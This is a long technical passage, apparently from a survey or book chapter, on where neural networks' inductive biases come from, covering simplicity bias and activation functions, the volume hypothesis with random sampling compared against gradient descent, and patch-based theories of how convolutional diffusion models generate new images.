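Tanh networks can lose much of their preference for simplicity, so this preference cannot be a property of all neural networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that produce it. They drew random weights for networks with two continuous inputs and computed the output at every point of a grid, which gives a grayscale picture of the function. They measured the complexity of each picture by how much short waves contribute to it, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

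ReLU networks produced smooth, simple pictures at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, the pictures became much more complex as the networks became deeper or the weights larger. Two common components lowered the complexity: layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in each layer to a standard size, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so let information bypass the nonlinear step. Multiplying parts of the network with one another raised the complexity. Layer width had no effect.

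Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any wavelength. Its weights directly set the strength of each wave, and with random weights its pictures look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but they report that it is practically useless because it has no bias toward any level of complexity.

Teney and colleagues then tested whether the bias of untrained networks carries over to trained ones. The task was to add up a list of whole numbers, divide the sum by M, and say whether the remainder was at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the correct answer flips as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions, provided that the input to each activation function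 was multiplied by a suitable constant. A larger constant makes the untrained network more complex, and for the bell-shaped function the best constant rose as M fell. This is the expected result if a network does best when the complexity it is biased toward matches that of the target.

But matching complexity was not always enough. Some activation functions failed whatever constant Teney and colleagues chose, which they take as a sign that complexity captures only part of a network's inductive bias.

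In another experiment, training started from weights that gave a complex function, in an architecture that favors simple ones, and did not lead to a complex solution. The architecture therefore seems to matter more than the complexity of the starting function.

### Tasks on which less simplicity helps

If the bias toward simplicity is only one possible bias, it should hurt performance on some tasks. Mingard and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks can do worse than chance on the parity function, which is true when an odd number of inputs are 1. Parity is an artificial case, and Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for more practical ones in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025). They learned an activation function for each dataset, defining it by its height at about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. They trained a network with the activation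 function held fixed, then adjusted the function to reduce the error on held-out examples, and started again with new random weights.

On image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search began from ReLU, it ended at a smooth curve very similar to GELU, which was already widely used. Researchers have long tested their designs on image classification, so they may have settled on ReLU partly because it suits that task.

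But when the same networks had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, learned activation functions gave clearly better results, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks often did worse than decision trees, which classify by a series of yes/no questions about single columns. Learned activation functions closed this gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU was already quite good for some of them.

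The largest gain was on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. A single activation function learned for all of them averaged 61.5 percent accuracy, compared with 19.9 percent for ReLU.

These results show that a different inductive bias can help, but they are weaker evidence that complexity is the reason. Teney and colleagues selected the activation functions for accuracy, which may have improved other things as well. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, networks with learned functions and with ReLU differed in accuracy even when they were equally complex. The study's main measure of complexity is also how much a trained network's output rises and falls between pairs of training examples, so it partly describes the result of training rather than a prior. For one of the tables, Teney and colleagues came closer to measuring a prior. They changed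 the trained weights at random and found that the nearby functions were also more complex for the most accurate model.

### Is the prior a more exact dormitive virtue?

A critic could object that P(f) only measures a disposition. Saying that training returned a simple function because networks have a measured tendency to compute simple functions would then explain no more than Argan's answer about opium. If Argan had given opium to a thousand people and reported what percentage fell asleep, he still wouldn't have explained why it causes sleep.

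Argan's percentage, however, counts the same events he was asked to explain. P(f) describes untrained networks, whereas the question is what trained networks compute. The two could have differed, because gradient descent visits only a tiny part of the possible weight settings and could have favored complex functions even though most settings give simple ones. P(f) is like Pert and Snyder's measurement of how opiates bind to tissue, which they made without observing sleep.

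The bias can also be changed by varying σ_w, and trained networks then change in the expected direction. This is not a perfectly clean intervention in Woodward's sense, because σ_w determines the starting point of training as well as the prior. Large weights could make a tanh network harder to train well for reasons unrelated to the prior. That is less likely to be the full explanation, because the Bayesian prediction works for both values of σ_w without any information about training.

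The prior explains what training returns, but a critic can still ask why random weights favor simple functions, and there is only a partial answer. A network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so its answers to similar inputs tend to agree unless something separates them, as large weights do in a deep tanh network. For infinitely large networks, this agreement can be calculated. For ordinary ones, Mingard and colleagues say it is an open question how quickly the bias toward simple functions fades as the weights grow.

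A more serious limitation is that the full argument, from a measured prior to a successful prediction, exists only for small systems, namely functions of seven inputs. The width of the networks seems to matter less, because a calculation for infinitely wide networks closely matched the trained networks of width 40. But a network for photographs has too many possible functions for anyone to count repeats. To estimate probabilities for a convolutional network, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to consider just its labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and use a mathematical approximation.

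Researchers also measure simplicity differently from one experiment to the next, using patterns in a string, boundaries between classes, or waves in a picture. For functions of binary inputs, they have shown that many such measures are correlated. In 2023, Mingard and colleagues knew of no similar comparison for the usual image datasets. If the measures are not correlated there, a result for one may not support a claim about another.

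The argument extends to large language models mostly by analogy. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from untrained versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found that the sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing the activation function raised or lowered their complexity, much as in small networks. The architecture is therefore biased before training, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that bias remains after training on a large body of text. Mingard and colleagues themselves expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

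### The four questions applied to the prior

The prior does better on the first question than texture bias or low rank. Researchers can measure it before training, without labels, and then compare it with what trained networks compute.

The bias depends on both how the architecture turns weights into functions and how the weights are distributed. Teney and colleagues identified several components that matter, above all the activation function. These components act together, so locating the bias in any one of them would be misleading. For example, a tanh network can also favor simple functions if it has small weights or residual connections.

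Changing these components has mostly had the predicted effect. For functions of seven inputs, the prior predicts roughly how complex the learned functions will be. For images and the remainder tasks, it predicts only whether test error should rise or fall, and only when the target's complexity is known. The prior does not explain why real targets are so often simple.

The results for tanh and for the white-noise network refute the claim that all neural networks favor simple functions. A narrower claim is that a network predicts well on simple targets only if its prior favors simple functions strongly enough to offset their small number. This would be false if the white-noise network, or another with a nearly uniform prior, learned such targets from few examples as well as a ReLU network does. The claim that a network succeeds when its bias matches the data is harder to refute. If a network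 with the right complexity fails, as some did on the remainder tasks, one can always say that its bias didn't match the data in some other respect.

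## Random sampling against gradient descent: which of the two carries the bias

For functions of seven binary inputs, the prior over functions predicts fairly well how complex the trained networks' functions will be, without accounting for gradient descent. If the same were true for photographs, gradient descent would matter only as a fast way to find weights that fit the training data. A network with such weights found by random sampling should then predict new cases about as well as a trained one.

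*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed what researchers now call the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up most of the space. An optimizer that reaches a fitting setting without favoring any region would then probably find one that generalizes well. This argument combines a claim about the space with a claim about the optimizer. Even if the claim about the space is false, gradient descent could still generalize by finding good settings that are rare.

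Chiang and colleagues showed that bad weight settings exist by training small networks, with 2 to 20 hidden units, to fit 11 examples but fail on five test examples. Ordinary training does not return such solutions. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020) had already compared 13 optimizers on one network and found that the network generalized far better than a linear model whichever one was used. No particular optimizer seems to be necessary, but optimizers that improve the weights step by step could share a bias toward solutions that generalize.

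### Guess and check

The most direct test uses no optimizer. Guess and check draws all the weights at random, again and again, until the network classifies every training example correctly. Because the procedure never adjusts a draw, it returns each function f with exactly the probability P(f | S) that Bayes' rule gives. If the resulting network predicts well, the cause must be the architecture, the distribution of the weights and the data.

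The cost depends on p, the probability that a single draw fits. The expected number of draws E includes the first one, plus another E if the first one fails:

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p

If one draw in a million fits, guess and check needs a million draws on average, and there is a 37 percent chance that the first million all fail.

For larger training sets, p becomes too small for random sampling to be practical. A function that answers by coin toss fits n yes/no labels with a probability of 1/2^n, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, random guessing fits 30 examples with a probability of 1 in 10^30. A random network can do better or worse than random guessing because it favors some functions over others. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates this kind of probability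 for Pythia 31M, a very small language model by current standards. The chance of drawing weights that behave almost exactly like the trained model's is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

### A million training runs and a million random samples

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) avoids this computation with an approximation. When the layers of a random network are infinitely wide, its outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two images are correlated. One can therefore sample the outputs of an infinitely wide network that fits the training data without drawing any weights.

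Their main experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, labeled even or odd, and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, so there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, functions that fit the training set. They trained the network with SGD a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run once the network made no training errors. They then drew a million samples from the approximation.

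The two procedures mostly returned the same functions. The 913 functions that both found accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD results and 99.96 percent of the random samples. A few tens of functions made up 90 percent of each. These functions were also unusually accurate, since only about one in 10^25 possible functions makes three or fewer errors on the test images. Average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for random sampling, so the optimizer gave no advantage here.

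Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on 45,000 film reviews. They also added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, to a convolutional network. This made the most probable function with a single test error more common both under random sampling and among networks trained with Adam, a variant of SGD. One would expect this if the prior shapes the result of training. They conclude that the prior is the main source of the bias and that the choice of optimizer has a smaller effect.

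The approximation is exact only for infinite width, and Mingard and colleagues mention that other researchers found larger differences when they sampled networks of finite width. Its criterion is also stricter than that of guess and check, because outputs must be close to the label values of −1 and 1 instead of only on the right side of zero. When Mingard and colleagues required only correct labels, the probabilities still agreed, but less closely. They suspect that a second approximation, which they needed for that version, caused this.

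### The same test on sixteen images

Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check itself on very small training sets. They also tried pattern search, a trial-and-error method that uses no gradients. They report that both methods reached test accuracies comparable to SGD's, and conclude that the bias does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a range wide enough to produce very large outputs. For two classes, let m be the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the other. The usual training loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the size of its gradient with respect to m is 1/(1 + e^m). At m = 1 this is about 0.27, but at m = 20 it is about two billionths. Once such a network classifies its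 few training images correctly, the gradient is therefore almost zero and SGD practically stops.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison on 16 images of zeros and sevens from MNIST, with 2,000 small convolutional networks from each method. With weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3 percent. The accuracy of guess and check hardly changed, because rescaling the weights of these ReLU networks does not change their classifications.

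They also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but in almost every case further training improved their test accuracy. On this task, the parameter settings that generalize well must therefore be only a small part of those that fit the training data, and SGD moves toward them.

To find out what the architecture contributes, Peleg and Hein tested whether changing the size of the networks affected SGD and guess and check in the same way. They used three architectures and at most 32 training images from two classes of MNIST, or 24 from two classes of CIFAR-10. As the networks became wider, SGD improved, but guess and check stayed about the same, as did the probability that a random draw fits the training data. The benefit of width must therefore come from SGD. Extra layers made guess and check worse, and SGD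 either got worse too or stayed level. Peleg and Hein attribute this harm to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

Chiang and colleagues concluded that wider networks have more room for good solutions. They compared networks with similar training loss, after dividing each network's outputs by the size of its weights. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how sharply the output changes with the image, the trend with width reversed. They base their own conclusions on average accuracy, which needs no such rescaling.

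### Counting weight settings without drawing them

With more than a few dozen examples, researchers have to estimate the volumes indirectly, using methods from physics. Physicists call the logarithm of such a volume an entropy. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated this entropy for small networks that classify points along spirals. At zero or very low training error, the settings with the most volume had very high test accuracy, and more so in deeper networks.

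Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks. To estimate how much volume belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance, they used molecular dynamics, treating the weights as the positions of particles and simulating their motion. At low training loss, the networks with the most volume generally did at least as well on test data as SGD-trained networks. The advantage was larger in narrower networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that in one example it disappears once the network is wide enough.

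Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues used large samples. To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, so measuring volume means counting the possible settings of the weights. But even their smallest network has 75,958 weights, and thus about 10^22,866 possible settings.

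They counted with the Wang-Landau algorithm. Suppose that, among the settings that fit, those with 75 percent test accuracy are a thousand times as common as those with 80 percent. A random walk that flips a few weights at a time would spend about a thousand times as long at 75 percent. The algorithm keeps a running estimate g of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move with probability

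min(1, g(old) / g(new))

and raises g a little for whatever combination it is at. Common combinations thus become harder to enter, until the walk spends nearly equal time at each one. The ratio of the two values of g is then about 1,000. The longest of these runs took 645 hours.

The table gives test accuracies in percent. The figure for random sampling is the most common accuracy among all settings that fit every training image. The number of such settings falls so steeply above and below this accuracy that random sampling would almost certainly give a result close to it. GD is gradient descent on the whole training set at each step. The "deeper" network has a second convolutional layer, and the "wider" network has twice as many units in its hidden layer.

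| Training images | Network | MNIST, random | MNIST, GD | MNIST, SGD | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, GD | Fashion-MNIST, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
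| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

SGD's lead over random sampling averages about 23 points with 30 training images, 10 points with 300 and 8.5 points with 600. GD's lead averages about 27, 14 and 11 points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They also found that as the training set grows, the accuracies of the settings that fit it cluster more tightly around the most common value.

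Most of the decline comes between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases, though its accuracy varies so much between runs that these changes may be noise. At 600, gradient training is still ahead in every row, by 5 to 14 points. A lead in points also tends to shrink because both methods make fewer errors as the data grows. Random sampling with the base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as GD on 30 MNIST images and 2.2 times as many on 600. This ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST, but it falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. So the results only partly agree with the proposed reconciliation, and they don't show that the lead would vanish with more data.

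Sample size may not be the whole explanation, because the studies also differ in what they count as a fit. The two studies with evidence against the hypothesis count any network with no training errors, even one that barely gets each example right. Yang and colleagues look at networks with low training loss, and the main comparison by Mingard and colleagues requires outputs close to the target numbers. A stricter standard may exclude many of the poor networks that guess and check would return.

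For larger networks there is only indirect evidence. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of the neighborhood around a trained network's weights from how far one can move in random directions before the network's behavior changes noticeably. They trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each, one normally and the other to fit the training set but do badly on a separate set of images. The second had a smaller neighborhood, as the volume hypothesis would suggest. But comparing two neighborhoods gives little evidence about total volume, because there could be vastly more of the small ones. Scherlis and Belrose also acknowledge that their estimates may be far from the true volumes.

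### Wide and deep factorizations

In matrix factorization, gradient descent from small initial weights tends to increase the rank step by step, and so to fill in the missing entries of a low-rank table correctly. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that random sampling, or guess and check, gets worse at this task as the factorization gets wider and better as it gets deeper. The volume hypothesis therefore fails when the width is large relative to the depth. The paper describes this as the first standard case in which guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent.

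The 2 by 2 table with 2, 3 and 6 as its known entries shows why guess and check does worse as width grows. With an inner dimension of 1, any factors that fit the known entries put a 1 in the empty cell. In general, each entry of a two-layer factorization is a sum of products of two weights, and the inner dimension is the number of products. As it grows, with the weights scaled down to keep the entries at a normal size, the entries behave increasingly like independent draws from a bell curve. The three known entries then carry almost no information about the fourth, so guess and check fills it with a random number.

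Depth works in the opposite direction. Each additional random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply across layers. If every layer doubled the ratio between the two largest singular values, ten layers would make the largest about a thousand times the second. The product is then close to rank 1 before any training, so random factors that fit the known entries also tend to have a low-rank product, which helps if the true table has low rank.

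These results do not carry over directly to image classifiers. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, width made no difference to guess and check and depth made it worse, while in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, width helped it and depth had mixed effects. One likely reason is that images resemble one another. Even an infinitely wide random network gives correlated outputs for similar images, which is how Mingard and colleagues got good predictions from one. Two columns of a table have no such similarity for the architecture to use.

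### Good solutions depend on the target

Pakman and colleagues doubt that volume could be a basic explanation even if the experiments had supported it. They call it "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundation, because the training set alone does not determine which settings generalize well.

The claim that good solutions fill most of the space is neither true nor false of a network and a training set until someone specifies the target. Suppose a network classifies 96 of 100 test images correctly in a task with two classes. If the correct answers for the test images were reversed, the same weights would get only 4 right, although they would fit the training data as well as before. Every region of weight space would also keep its volume, but the settings that used to count as good would now count as bad.

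Once the target is fixed, the claim that most of the volume of settings that fit the training data generalizes has a definite meaning, but it does not explain why guess and check generalizes. The average accuracy of guess and check is, by definition, the average over all those settings, weighted by volume, so the claim only restates the result.

The charge of tautology does not apply to gradient descent, because gradient descent need not select settings in proportion to their volume. Whether it does is an empirical question, and for 16 images of zeros and sevens it did not. Scherlis and Belrose also think training probably does not sample exactly by volume. They consider a weaker claim more realistic, that volume determines only how likely training is to end in one low-loss region rather than another.

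Simplicity bias survives the objection, because one can define and measure the prior over functions without mentioning a target. Let p now be the prior probability of the target function itself. The target always fits the training data, so guess and check stops after at most 1/p draws on average and cannot try many more functions than that. Classical theory for a limited set of functions then applies, and the number of examples needed for a test error of ε is roughly

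ln(1/p) / ε

If p is one in a million and ε is 5 percent, this comes to about 280 examples. For a complex target with a p of 1 in 2^1000, it is about 14,000. Pakman and colleagues take this argument from earlier work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. According to the argument, good solutions take up a large volume because the network is biased toward simple functions and the target is simple.

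### The four questions applied to volume

Measuring the volume of good solutions requires test labels, so for random networks the volume only restates how well they predict. It is a separate quantity for trained networks, because one can estimate it without training anything, and it might or might not have matched their accuracy.

The comparison also shows roughly how much of the bias comes from the architecture and how much from the optimizer. On the zeros and sevens, where chance is 50 percent, guess and check gained about 33 points over chance and SGD about 46, so roughly 70 percent of SGD's gain required no optimizer. For the base network of Pakman and colleagues on MNIST, the same share, measured against GD, rises from 38 percent with 30 images to 83 percent with 600. These shares only approximate each contribution, because the optimizer's effect may depend on the architecture.

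Peleg and Hein rescaled the starting weights of ReLU layers, which changes how SGD proceeds but not the functions that random sampling returns. The 12.7 points that SGD gained therefore cannot come from the prior. Widening the networks also made the two methods' results diverge, whereas under the volume hypothesis they would be expected to improve together.

The claim that networks generalize whichever optimizer is used, because good solutions fill most of the space, is specific enough to test, and it fails for small training sets and for wide factorizations. The claim that replaced it, that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows, is harder to test because it allows for exceptions. A ten-point lead for gradient descent in networks with ordinary weights and several thousand training images would count against it. Such a test would need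 a faster way to count solutions, since counting them with 600 images and binary weights already took up to four weeks per network.

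## Convolutional diffusion models: a mechanism that predicts individual images

The explanations so far predict general features of what a network learns, such as the rank of a matrix, the complexity of a function or an average accuracy. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived a formula that predicts the individual outputs of one family of image generators, pixel by pixel. The formula follows from two assumptions about the network's bias. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, responded with a rival formula and argued that the bias comes from the training images, not the architecture.

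### Making an image by removing noise

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, each example starts as a clean image x₀ from the training set, and random noise of strength σ changes every pixel:

x = x₀ + σ × noise

The network receives a noisy image x and its noise level σ, and it is trained to predict the clean image x₀ with the smallest squared error. Since several clean images could have produced the same noisy one, the best prediction is an average of them.

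To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise at a high σ. The network's first estimate of the clean image is blurry. The procedure moves the noisy image a little toward this estimate, lowers σ and asks for a new estimate, usually for somewhere between ten and a few hundred steps. In the version that both studies use, no further randomness enters after the start, so the starting noise determines the finished image. (Both studies also shrink the image as the noise grows. The formulas here leave out this rescaling, which does not affect the argument.)

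### Why the best possible denoiser only copies

For a finite training set, anyone can write down the function with the lowest possible training error without training a network. It is an average of the training images xᵢ, weighted by how close each is to the noisy image:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

Here ‖x − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels of x and xᵢ. At high noise levels the weights are similar and the output is a blend of the training images. As σ falls, the closest training image gets more of the weight. The noisy image then moves toward it, which raises its weight further, and the process ends at an exact copy of a training image.

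With realistic image sizes this happens early. Suppose the training set is two images of 1,024 pixels each, one black (every pixel −1) and one white (every pixel 1). The formula gives the white image exp(2S/σ²) times the weight of the black one, where S is the sum of the noisy pixels. If generation starts from noise with σ = 10, S is typically about 320 above or below zero. One image then gets about 600 times the weight of the other, at a stage when a person would see only noise.

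Trained diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images, but most of what they generate is new. Lukoianov and colleagues add weak noise to a CIFAR-10 photograph that was not in the training set. In a single step, a trained network returns something close to that photograph, whereas the formula returns the nearest training image.

In the earlier cases, many functions fitted the training data equally well, but a diffusion model's training objective, averaged over all possible noise, has a single best solution. A network that generates new images has not reached it. In practice, training samples only some of the noise. When the noise is weak, the noisy training images stay close to the originals, so the network almost never receives an input far from all of them. Lukoianov and colleagues call the regions far from every original "sampling voids". Training barely constrains the network's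 outputs there, and generating a new image requires passing through these regions.

### Two constraints and the formula they imply

Kamb and Ganguli identified two simple properties of convolutional networks that would keep them from reaching the optimum. Locality means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around it. Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the same rule applies at every position. Convolutional layers tend to produce both, because each layer combines neighboring pixels with the same weights everywhere.

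They then asked which function has the lowest training error among all functions that satisfy both constraints. The answer has the same form as before, with patches in place of whole images. For a pixel p it is

f(x)ₚ = Σₖ wₖcₖ, where wₖ = exp(−‖xₚ − yₖ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖xₚ − yⱼ‖²/2σ²)

In this formula, xₚ is the patch of the noisy image around p, the yₖ are all the patches of that size in the training images, and cₖ is the center pixel of yₖ. The formula estimates a pixel by comparing its surroundings with every training patch and averaging their center pixels, giving the best matches the most weight.

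Either constraint can also apply alone, which gives four versions:

| Constraints | What the formula compares | What it generates |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole images | Copies of training images |
| Equivariance | Whole images, shifted in every possible way | Shifted copies |
| Locality | Patches at the same position in each training image | Mosaics in which every patch keeps its original position |
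| Both | Patches from any position | Mosaics of patches from anywhere |

Locality therefore makes new images possible. In the black and white example, the sum over a patch of 3 by 3 pixels is typically about 30 at the start, so the formula gives one color less than twice the weight of the other. In most patches, the two colors still have similar weights, so distant parts of the image can later settle on different colors.

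Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel of the finished image equals the center of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. If the training set is one all-black image and one all-white image, each pixel therefore has the majority color of the 3 by 3 square around it. A 32 by 32 image made of 16 horizontal bands, each two rows high and either black or white, always satisfies this condition, since at least six of the nine pixels in each square match the center. This pattern alone allows 2^16 = 65,536 different images.

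Real networks are usually not fully equivariant near the edges of an image, because they pad it with zeros so that the convolution has values to multiply there. This padding lets the output depend on a pixel's distance from the border. Kamb and Ganguli adjust the formula so that it compares edge patches only with training patches at the same distance from the same edge.

The theory does not determine how large the patches should be. In trained networks, an output pixel depends on a wide area when the noise is strong and on a few neighboring pixels at the end. Kamb and Ganguli therefore tried a range of patch sizes at each noise level and kept the one whose estimates best matched the trained network's. They did this on separate runs from those used for the later comparison. The formula has no trained weights, but its patch sizes come from a trained network.

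### The comparison, image by image

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula by giving it and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the two finished images. They trained two convolutional architectures. One was a small eight-layer ResNet, in which each output pixel can depend on at most a 17 by 17 patch of input pixels at any one step. The other was a U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions and in which each output pixel can depend on the entire image. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (faces), all at about 32 by 32 pixels.

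The table gives each network's median r² over 100 images. An r² of 1 means the prediction accounts for all the variation among the pixels of the network's image.

| Network and dataset | Patches from any position | Patches from the same position | Whole images (copying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
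| ResNet, CelebA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| U-Net, MNIST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| U-Net, Fashion-MNIST | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| U-Net, CelebA | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The copying formula already scores 0.80 for the U-Net on Fashion-MNIST, presumably because many pictures of clothing look alike, so the 0.93 there is less impressive than the 0.90 on CIFAR-10. In these runs the networks took 150 steps and the formula took 20. When both took 20, most scores were lower (for example, 0.82 instead of 0.90 for the U-Net on CIFAR-10). Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

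A prediction about individual images is much easier to get wrong than a prediction about averages. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and there were 100 images for each network, but Kamb and Ganguli adjusted only one patch size per step. A formula with the wrong mechanism could still have generated plausible pictures, but it would have had little chance of generating the same picture as the network from the same noise.

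The formula also matches the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST sometimes generate trousers with three legs or shirts with three sleeves, and the formula often does the same from the same noise. In the formula, this happens because the patches are less than about five pixels wide late in the process, so one part of the image can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs have formed elsewhere.

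In one experiment, Kamb and Ganguli removed the border of zeros, which gives the network a clue about position, and let the convolution wrap around to the opposite edge. A ResNet trained on MNIST then generated textures more than digits. The corresponding version of the formula did too, although its agreement with the network was weaker (0.77).

The faces are an exception. The ResNet's faces match the formula that allows patches from any position, but the U-Net's faces are better structured and match the formula that keeps each patch in its original position. Kamb and Ganguli point out that the U-Net can determine a pixel's position anywhere in the image because its outputs can depend on the distant border, while the ResNet's cannot. Position is also useful for these faces because eyes and mouths appear in about the same place in every picture.

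Attention layers combine information from all parts of an image, so they violate the locality assumption. The formula, using patch sizes from the ResNet, still scored 0.77 for a U-Net with attention that others had trained on CIFAR-10. In the largest group of images, the network seems to have turned part of the formula's mosaic into a recognizable object and smoothed the background. The formula does not explain how the network does this.

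### The case for the training images

Lukoianov and colleagues accept that local dependence matters for generating new images, but deny that convolution causes this locality. They note that a U-Net's output can depend on the whole image, so its architecture does not force it to be local. Diffusion transformers, which use attention instead of convolution, also generate new images. And a theory that takes its patch sizes from a trained network cannot explain those sizes.

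Their alternative starts from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser among those that are linear, meaning that each output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of the input pixels. For training images centered on zero it is

W = U diag(λᵢ² / (λᵢ² + σ²)) Uᵀ

The columns of U are the principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation in the training images, and λᵢ² is the variance of each. The filter keeps patterns that vary a lot compared with the noise and suppresses the rest.

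A two-pixel example shows how this produces locality. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum and difference are the principal components, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. If σ² = 1, the best linear estimate of the first pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbor's. If σ² = 0.01, it is 0.95 times its own value plus 0.04 times its neighbor's. A distant pixel uncorrelated with both would get a weight of zero at either noise level. The area that affects the estimate therefore shrinks as the noise falls, as it does in trained networks, although the calculation doesn't involve an architecture.

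To compare this with real networks, Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly an output pixel responds to small changes in each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar sensitivity patterns, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of centered faces, the U-Net's pattern varied with the position of the output pixel and followed correlations in the data, such as those between the two eyes, rather than forming a compact patch.

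They also added a letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in a random color each time, so that the pixels under the letter varied together. They then trained a U-Net from scratch on these images. When the noise was weak compared with the added letter, a W appeared in the network's sensitivity pattern, even when the letter was faint. The architecture had not changed, so the new pattern must have come from the images.

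Their own predictor keeps the form of Kamb and Ganguli's formula but replaces the square patches. For each output pixel, it compares only the input pixels that the Wiener filter gives at least 2 percent of its largest weight. It uses training images in their original position, because adding shifted copies did not improve the results. The table shows average r² over 128 images, this time for predicting the output of a U-Net without attention. The second patch-based method, from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, derives its patch shapes from a trained network's sensitivity.

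| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images (copying) | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation* | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter alone | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second network, different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

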